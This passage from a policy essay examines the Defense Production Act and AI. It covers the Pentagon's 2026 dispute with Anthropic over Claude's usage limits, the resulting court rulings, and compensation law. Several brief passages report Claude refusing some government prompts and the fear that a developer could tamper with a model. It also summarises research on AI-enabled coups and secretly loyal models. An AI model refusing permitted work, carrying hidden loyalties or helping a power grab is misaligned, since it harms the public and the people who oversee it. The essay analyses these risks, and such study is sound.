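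The Act sometimes lapses. It expired in October 2025, and Congress restored it in November. An earlier gap, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered all of the fighting in the Gulf War. Congress would probably act faster in a domestic emergency, but even a few days' delay matters when the attackers are using AI.

The main proposal for a longer renewal is the DPA Modernization Act, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April 2026. It would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031, and several of its changes would affect AI:

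- The president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.
- Controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market could last no more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days.
- The maximum fine for ignoring an information demand would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- Departments would have to report each year on how they plan to use the Act, including the results of a tabletop exercise.
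- A new subcommittee would study emerging technology, including AI and semiconductors.

The exercises would be especially useful because they could show whether a department knew how to order computing time before it had to. The limit on Title I might constrain a president less than it seems to, because a president can declare a national emergency with a signature and dozens are already in force. But the order would have to address the emergency, which would make it harder for a president to use the Act in an ordinary contract dispute with a developer.

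By August the Senate had no companion bill. In June, House members had tried to attach the legislation to the annual defence bill through an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026). Others, including Palmer (2026) in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed a plain extension to 2031 with no reforms. The defence bill was still before Congress in early December. A plain extension would be the easiest way to avoid a lapse, but it would leave the disputed questions about AI unresolved.

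### A general tool of economic intervention

Some critics think Congress should reduce these powers rather than apply them to a new industry. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a law for wartime mobilisation has become a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. Grabow says administrations of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour.

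Biden used the Defense Production Act for clean energy and Trump used it for fossil fuels. In October 2026 Trump announced up to $150 million for American oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The administration said this would lower fuel prices, but experts were sceptical (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). Funding under the Act also went to a pipeline carrying natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). In 2025 the Pentagon used Title III to buy $400 million of shares in a mining company, MP Materials, although the Act does not explicitly mention buying shares.

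People other than libertarians share this concern. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, Farber (2026) joked that a truly socialist president should read the Act carefully. A later president could use the same powers much more aggressively than a predecessor did.

Defenders reply that the Act is still needed despite occasional misuse. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a Hudson Institute report, Schadlow accepts that some of the Act's hundreds of uses had little to do with defence, but credits it with filling gaps in emergencies. During the pandemic, for example, members of Congress criticised Trump for being too slow to use the Act in 2020, and both his administration and Biden's used it to speed up vaccine contracts.

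Grabow's criticism is strongest against Title III, where officials choose which companies receive money and usually have time to ask Congress first. A ten-day order for computing during a cyberattack is much closer to the Act's original purpose. But both rely on the same elastic definition of national defence, and nothing in Title I now stops a president from applying it to an ordinary commercial disagreement. For AI, Congress could keep the emergency power and address much of the objection by requiring each order to have a written finding, a short expiry date, and compensation for customers who lose their chips.

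## The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act in a commercial disagreement with Anthropic. The company would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond those set by law. Within days the administration dropped the threat and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, so no court has decided whether the government could have compelled the company. Two federal courts have issued conflicting rulings on the label.

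### A contract with two prohibitions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out mostly undisputed facts. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. In July 2025, it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

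Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for these customers, allowing them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and attack a target by itself.

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions in its contract. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic would have had to find out some other way and then rely on contract law.

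### The demand, the deadline and the label

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum ordering that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes its call for models "free from usage policy constraints".

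Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the undersecretary handling the talks, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Lin described the private negotiations as respectful, but the two sides were blunter in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and news reports quoted Hegseth rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

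Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

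Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred every company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the ban would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, both large Pentagon contractors, and so from the computing it needs to operate.

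The talks continued even then. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic went to court on 9 March.

### Two things an order might have demanded

Hegseth never issued an order under the Act, so nobody knows exactly what it would have required. It would more likely have demanded the same Claude without the usage terms, because Hegseth had complained about those terms. A more extreme order would have required Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. Rozenshtein treats these as different legal questions, and facts that later came out in court bear on both.

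On the first demand, the contract's history supports the government's argument that Claude without the usage terms is the same product. The prohibitions had no technical effect, so they look more like conditions of sale than part of the model.

Anthropic's defence would have depended on showing that the limits were established terms of sale. The evidence for that is mixed, and the question seems closer than either side would have admitted. Anthropic had waived many restrictions for the military and was willing to waive more, which suggests its terms were negotiable. But the two prohibitions had appeared in every version of its Pentagon terms, and the Pentagon had accepted them.

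Compelled retraining would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. Anthropic could also have argued that the order violated its right to free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, although several justices questioned how far this principle extends. If training a model is a similar editorial choice, an order to retrain Claude would make Anthropic express values it rejects. Amodei has described the training as giving Claude an identity, character and values, which would support that argument. Lawyers disagree about whether the principle covers AI training.

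Retraining would also be of little use in a crisis that lasts days. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement for a deployed Claude model rather than patch it like ordinary software, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers then test the replacement before use.

In practice the first demand could lead to the second. A model supplied without usage terms may still refuse a task because of its training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. If the Pentagon had forced Anthropic to drop its terms and Claude had then refused to select targets, officials would have needed a second order to retrain it, and that order would have had a much weaker legal basis.

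Hegseth may not have planned to go that far. Rozenshtein wrote before the deadline that the threat only had to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, whether or not the government could win in court. Anthropic did not change course, and the threat later damaged the government's case. Lin reasoned that officials who had just considered treating Claude as essential to national security could hardly have believed its maker was a saboteur.

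### The Pentagon's position

The Pentagon's argument starts from accountability for the use of force. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws that limit the military, and courts can enforce those laws. On this view, a company that adds its own limits sets part of military policy without answering to any of them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's agenda, filed a brief on the government's side. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses of it. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote in April that the military needs "full access" to any model built into its sensitive systems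 (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

Michael declared that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. The practical worry is that an officer responding to a missile attack could not wait for that call. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the designation was unlawful, but they agreed that a supplier that can restrict uses during operations creates a single point of failure.

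A restriction can also cause trouble without anyone enforcing it. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. A commander who heard about the conversation might still have wondered whether the next operation would go as smoothly.

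Michael's written justification for the label went further, claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. If true, this would have been the best reason for the label, but it was wrong. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then relied on a narrower fear, that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. That fear has some basis, because tests of a large model can miss rare behaviour. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

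### Anthropic's position

Anthropic had a different objection to each use. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its users intended, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about the law, a promise to obey it offers less protection than it seems to, because the government could lawfully buy or collect scattered records that only AI could assemble into a detailed picture of millions of people.

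Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits were based on what Anthropic knew about its models' failures, and did not question the military's expertise in running operations. The company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree. It also maintained that the two prohibitions had not affected any government mission.

The surveillance argument supports a lasting contractual limit better than the weapons argument does. The people at risk from surveillance have no part in the contract and might never learn they were watched. The weapons argument depends on how well the models perform, which will change, and the Pentagon runs its own tests. It gives a developer good reason to warn its customer and to refuse to guarantee the result, but it does not show that the developer should have the final say on when a weapon is ready. Both sides could instead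 have agreed in peacetime on the tests a model must pass before it is used in a weapon, and named them in the contract.

Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic could decide for the country what rules should govern military AI. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set them, and that a developer would be far more comfortable selling to the military if it did.

### One label under two laws

Hegseth made two designations under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Officials had seldom used either law. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one earlier public case, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. They found none with an American target.

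| | Section 3252 (enacted after a 2010 Senate report) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon can protect | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to reply, which the Pentagon can postpone if the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
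| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Lin, who on 26 March had suspended the measures before her, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology when announcing the measures, and Michael had listed the company's hostility "through the press" among the reasons that the risk it posed had grown. The government argued that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. But it also maintained that Anthropic might tamper with Claude regardless of what the contract allowed, and Lin took this to mean that the company would have faced the measures even if it had accepted the term.

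Lin then read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, which does not cover a supplier openly insisting on its terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps, producing no analysis of milder measures. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Anthropic had received no warning or chance to reply, which violated its right to due process. The government also admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

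Lin decided to cancel the designation and bar agencies from carrying out the measures. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else. Anthropic lost one argument, that Trump had no constitutional power to tell agencies to stop using its products.

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, giving the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" less weight than the problem of judges managing military procurement during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's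 decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The conversation about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision were enough. Henderson dissented, partly over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition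 of a supply chain risk.

The wording of the two laws partly explains the difference. Section 4713 does not require a supplier to be an adversary, and it also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. A judge could stretch those words to cover restrictions that a developer trains into its own model, although the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", suggest more hostile conduct.

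The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and the wording of the statutes does not explain that disagreement. The refused term and a wish to retaliate were probably both motives. The refused term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why there was a ban on private business unrelated to the military. That ban was part of the case before Lin, and the breadth of the measures in that case makes Lin's finding of retaliation persuasive.

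The majority's emphasis on unpredictability is harder to confine to Anthropic, because all frontier models sometimes refuse requests or behave in ways their developers did not expect. If that and a disputed contract term are enough to justify the label, the Pentagon could apply it to almost any developer it was negotiating with. A developer that states its limits openly might even be at greater risk than one whose terms are vague.

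### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). It also cited the conflict with Lin's decision. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

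*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own records describe different threats. The laws' history mainly concerns foreign suppliers. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that Congress had companies such as Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE in mind when it passed the 2018 law. But Congress wrote "any person", and judges who put the text first could reasonably apply those words as written.

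Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. The court had not decided when the article appeared on 20 November, and there is no sign that it had by 5 December.

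Until it does, both rulings stand. The Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic.

### What happened to the government's own access

The clearest documented effect is that agencies lost a tool they were using. On 27 February the General Services Administration, which runs shared technology for the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, sent the company stop-work orders, though it is unclear whether they covered those tests.

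Managers at the Department of Homeland Security, which would probably lead the response to the hypothetical attack on hospitals, ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools for all staff. If the attack had come in early March, another department's dispute over weapons and surveillance would have kept those staff from using Claude for repairs that neither prohibition covered.

Meanwhile the military kept using Claude. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that American strikes on Iran, hours after Trump announced the ban, relied on Anthropic's technology. Hegseth had ordered the company to continue its service for up to six months, and Amodei had offered to help with a transition anyway. It is reassuring that the military kept its access through the worst moment of the dispute, but this was partly because Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model and did not want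 to leave the military without service.

Anthropic's private business suffered too. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

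The larger figures are predictions by Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed to news of the company's growth that spring, but Lin's March order had by then suspended most of the measures, so the growth is weak evidence of what they would have done. The separate exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld was never suspended, but it covers only Pentagon work and should cost the company much less.

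### Other developers and Anthropic's later dealings

The Pentagon quickly found alternatives to Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that other leading AI companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline, and that xAI had done so for classified work. OpenAI announced a classified contract the day after Hegseth labelled Anthropic, and the Pentagon later signed up several more companies for its classified networks.

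The threat may not explain those agreements, because some companies had already agreed and all of them had a commercial reason to replace Anthropic. OpenAI claimed to have kept limits much like Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein doubted that the published language was that strict, because it ties the limits to existing law and to Pentagon policies that the government can change. If they are right, OpenAI conceded the point that Anthropic had refused to concede. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as it says, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI much like those it punished Anthropic for insisting on.

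Anthropic kept working with the government. In April it briefed senior officials on its newest model, Mythos, before announcing Project Glasswing, and later gave government partners access to it. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. According to news reports around that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the NSA were starting to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a security risk weeks earlier.

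These dealings show that the dispute did not end Anthropic's cooperation, and its reports to officials about the encryption weaknesses later in the year are further evidence of this. The measures may still have done damage. A company under threat has good reason to demonstrate its usefulness, and Anthropic supported some of this work without charging its national security customers. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the cooperation came from goodwill and how much from caution.

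There is also no public example of a developer refusing a government request because of what happened to Anthropic. The evidence that others might become more reluctant consists of predictions. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies warned Lin that the measures could discourage open debate about AI's risks among the people who understand it best. Technology trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without warning. After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that contractors now faced more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA represents technology companies and had sided with Anthropic in court, so its view is unsurprising. But a company that cannot tell which contract terms might get it labelled a supply chain risk does have a reason to hesitate before selling to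 the Pentagon.

### Michael's warning in October

In October 2026 Michael widened the threat beyond Anthropic. He vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Developers had reason to take this seriously, because in June the Commerce Department had used an export control directive to take two Anthropic models offline.

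Export controls would let officials put pressure on a developer by restricting its sales until it agreed to change its terms or retrain a model. Officials would not have to prove that they could force it to make those changes, which was the uncertainty with the Defense Production Act. A court might see the restrictions as the same kind of punishment that Lin found unlawful, but the developer could lose a great deal of foreign business before the court ruled.

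Michael was also responsible for the Super Intelligence Force's system for reporting breaches and other problems. Fear of penalties might make some companies report more. Others might have their lawyers trim each report to the minimum, especially if it concerned a model they hoped to sell abroad. No public evidence yet shows that the warning has changed any company's terms or reports. Michael would be more likely to get early and candid reports if a different official were in charge of receiving them.

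## Limits on emergency powers and their effect on cooperation

A government that relies on voluntary help can keep a compulsory power in reserve. Supporters say the power makes companies keep their promises, and critics say it discourages them from cooperating. Either can be right, depending on whether cooperating makes a company less or more exposed to commandeering (government use of its product on terms it has not accepted).

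### The argument for compulsion

The argument for a compulsory power has four premises:

1. In some emergencies, the government will need something within days that only a few companies can supply.
2. One of those companies may refuse, or agree too slowly.
3. A contract cannot fully prevent this, because a court will usually only award money afterwards.
4. A legal power to compel would make refusal much less likely, mostly without anyone having to use it.

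The first premise is true of AI chips, since most are already in use and an emergency user has to displace someone. It holds less reliably for models. The Pentagon found other suppliers within weeks of its break with Anthropic, though a single developer may for some months have the only model good enough for a particular job.

Little evidence supports the second premise. There is no public case of a frontier developer refusing to help in an emergency. Anthropic refused a permanent change to its terms but kept serving the military in the meantime. A company whose own network was under attack might behave differently.

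The third premise is the strongest. Damages awarded two years later do not repair a hospital's software. A willing company may even want an order, because the Defense Production Act would protect it from lawsuits by the customers it displaced.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what officials demand. Baker, the former judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, observes that merely having a potential authority can give officials enough leverage to settle a matter by consultation. That works when both sides know who would win in court. One expert, whom Courthouse News identifies as Dodge, said nobody had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. Anthropic did not give in to a threat to use the Act in this way.

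The argument therefore justifies a power over computing time and services that companies already sell. It gives much weaker support to a power to change a model, because the threat is legally doubtful and the work needs willing engineers.

### The argument from trust

Critics argue that a broad power to compel companies leaves the government less prepared for a crisis. Fast help depends on things the government cannot obtain by order and companies must provide beforehand, such as early warnings, tested connections and engineers who know the officials. In the critics' view, a broad power makes companies think that working closely with the government will make them easier to commandeer, so they provide less.

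The first step of this argument is well supported. In the cryptography case, developers told officials about discoveries the officials would not have known to ask about.

The second step is plausible but hard to confirm. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned that the threat could undermine the Pentagon's own efforts to adopt AI. Several developers signed classified agreements soon afterwards, and Anthropic continued to report its findings, but a developer that had become more guarded would be unlikely to announce it.

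The third step is too broad. Airlines and AI developers have agreed to work with the military even though the Act has been in force for most of the past 76 years, so its existence does not seem to deter them. Companies have more reason to worry about officials using it to win a commercial dispute, because a signed agreement would then offer no protection.

Duffy points out in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI's stated remedy if the government broke the terms of their classified contract was to end the contract. Anthropic had also assumed that it could walk away, and the government then tried to cut it off from much of its private business.

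### An invented example of a company's choice

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to integrate with the government by connecting its model to official systems, joining drills and telling officials how much capacity it has. Let *b* be the yearly value of integrating, after costs and before any risk of commandeering. Let *L* be the company's loss if the government commandeers its model. Finally, let *p*(in) and *p*(out) be the yearly chances of that happening if the company integrates or stays out. The company does better by integrating when

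*b* > (*p*(in) − *p*(out)) × *L*

The table uses invented numbers. The loss *L* is $100 million. Integrating costs a reluctant company a net $5 million a year and earns a willing company $5 million a year. Each cell compares the expected yearly result of integrating with that of staying out.

| Rule | *p*(in) | *p*(out) | Reluctant company | Willing company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsory power | 0% | 0% | −$5m against $0: stays out | +$5m against $0: integrates |
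| Officials can compel only companies without an agreement | 0% | 10% | −$5m against −$10m: integrates | +$5m against −$10m: integrates |
| Officials can compel anyone, with equal likelihood | 10% | 10% | −$15m against −$10m: stays out | −$5m against −$10m: integrates |
| Officials can compel anyone, and also use the power in disputes with companies they depend on | 20% | 10% | −$25m against −$10m: stays out | −$15m against −$10m: stays out |

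The threat raises cooperation in the second row because signing an agreement removes the risk. In the third row, it changes neither company's decision, no matter how severe it is. In the last row, it deters a company that would have volunteered if the government had no power.

The reluctant company integrates as long as *p*(in) stays below 5 per cent, so the promise in the second row can be imperfect. If an emergency has a 10 per cent chance each year, the company has to believe that officials would honour the agreement more than half the time. Raising the penalty does not fix a bad rule, because a larger *L* gives a company in the last row even more reason to stay out.

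The Anthropic dispute looked more like the last row. The Pentagon had come to depend on Claude, and Duffy cites a senior defence official who complained that Anthropic's tools would be hard to disentangle and said the company would face consequences for that. Anthropic's closeness to the Pentagon seems to have made officials angrier. The companies that replaced it may have valued the work much more, which the formula would also predict.

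### The steel mills

The main constitutional limit on commandeering comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 2 June 1952 that President Truman's seizure of most American steel mills was unlawful. Truman had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over the mills on 8 April, during the Korean War and hours before a national strike. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

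According to Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and Truman had authority from neither. Congress could have authorised the seizure, but in 1947 it had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour disputes.

In 1952 the Defense Production Act still had its own seizure procedure, but Truman's lawyers said it was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Anyone drafting a power for AI faces the same risk, because officials will be tempted to invent another route if the lawful one takes too long.

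Courts have since relied heavily on a concurring opinion. Justice Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, described three situations:

- The president acts with Congress's authorisation, and presidential power is at its greatest.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, which leaves a "zone of twilight" where the result may depend on events.
- The president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, and presidential power is at its lowest.

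A rated order for computing time belongs in the first group while the Act is in force. An order to seize a data centre or a copy of model weights would be harder to classify, because Congress has let the Act's requisition power lapse. A developer would argue that Congress had refused the power, while the government would argue that Congress had taken no position. Jackson also mentioned a law for seizing plants that disobey compulsory government orders. A version remains in the military conscription statute, but it concerns articles for the armed forces, and nobody appears to have tried to use it on software.

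The case also shows how slowly courts can work. The steel companies won in the district court after 22 days, but the appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and they waited 55 days in all for the final decision. A ten-day order for AI computing would end long before then, so the practical question for many companies would be who pays.

### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co., Inc.* (1951), a mine owner sought compensation after the government ran its mine for part of 1943 to avert a strike. The U.S. Supreme Court held that even this temporary possession was a taking, and explained that the owner of a business is ordinarily due the reasonable value of its use. For the chips in the hospital example, that would be roughly the normal rent.

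The owner may receive no compensation if the government only restricts the business. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to close, to free workers and equipment for the war, but did not occupy the mines (FindLaw). The Supreme Court rejected the owners' claim for compensation in 1958. It had earlier refused to compensate oil companies whose terminals the Army destroyed to keep them from the enemy, and said no rigid rule could determine which wartime losses deserve payment (Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*).

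Customers displaced by an emergency order have the weakest claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, and the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output. The Court held that the government had frustrated the buyer's contract but had not taken it. A start-up that lost its reserved chips to an emergency order would probably also fail to show a taking, so any compensation would have to come from a statute or a contract.

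Model weights fit these cases badly because the government can copy them while the developer keeps running its model. But the developer would no longer be the only holder of its secret, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. The AI developer xAI has argued on similar grounds against a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, claiming that disclosure would destroy the value of its secrets, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown that the summaries threatened any actual secret, and xAI appealed (Lawfare). A developer ordered to hand over its weights could show such a threat much more easily.

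The price would still be difficult to set. Suppose ten days' private use of a model is worth $5 million, and a theft from the government's copy would cost the developer $5 billion. Even a 1 per cent chance of theft is then an expected loss of $50 million, ten times the value of the use. It would be fairer and cheaper for the government to accept liability for a theft than to pay for the risk in advance, and it would give officials a reason to guard the copy well.

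Free speech claims may not help a developer much against an emergency order. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, a dispute over an order to hand over a copy of the model could be mainly about payment. An order to retrain the model would raise a harder free speech question.

Some politicians think AI companies have a weak moral claim to full payment. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the companies built their models from other people's work without permission or compensation, and he wants the public to reclaim the wealth. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, answered that the Fifth Amendment still applies. An emergency order would not compensate writers and artists, though they may well deserve it.

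### A leader with emergency control of AI

Most limits on a leader depend on other people. A president who wants to break the law needs soldiers, officials and analysts to carry out the plan, and some of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could replace enough of these people to remove that check. They describe three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with sole access to powerful abilities such as hacking, strategic planning and weapons design.

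Emergency control could contribute to the first and third. An order might give one office sole use of an unreleased model and remove the usage terms that forbid mass surveillance. Secrecy, which a cyberattack partly justifies, would then keep legislators from finding out how the office used the model.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a more extreme case, in which the US government takes direct control of developing human-level AI. On a literal reading, the Defense Production Act might let a president control so much computing that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, even though the companies remained private. The paper notes that lawyers contest this, especially without approval from Congress and the courts. It proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block major decisions, an anonymous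 process for resolving staff's safety objections, and a plan for responding to a power grab inside the project. These ideas draw on interviews with experts, and nobody has tested them in such a project.

This fear hardly applies to ten days of hospital repairs on a tiny share of the world's AI compute. The danger lies in repeated renewals and in wider orders based on the precedent of the first. Jackson suspected that the framers of the US Constitution thought emergency powers would "tend to kindle emergencies". He gave the example of Germany after the First World War, where the president could suspend individual rights when public order was in danger. Governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years, and then Hitler obtained a suspension that nobody reversed. Britain also gave its ministers extraordinary powers in both world wars, but Parliament could dismiss those ministers. Jackson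 concluded that someone outside the executive must control its emergency powers.

### Companies with powers a government cannot call on

The danger of someone seizing power remains even if everything is left to the companies. Davidson and colleagues count company executives among those who might do so, because the people who control a model's training could make it secretly loyal to them. Officials with no access to the model would be unlikely to notice.

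A company acting honestly can also leave a government without the help it needs. If only one developer's model could find the flaws in hospital software and its board refused to help for fear of liability, voters would have no way to overrule the board. Foreign governments face the further risk that the United States will block their access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's June directive against Anthropic as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Customers can lose such access without notice, and their contracts usually give them no remedy. A government outside the United States might therefore get no help even from a developer willing to provide it.

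Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes public ownership as one answer, with the two companies becoming national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. That would end the private veto, but it would also give whoever controlled the government control of the models, staff and computing, so the outcome would depend heavily on how real the democratic control was.

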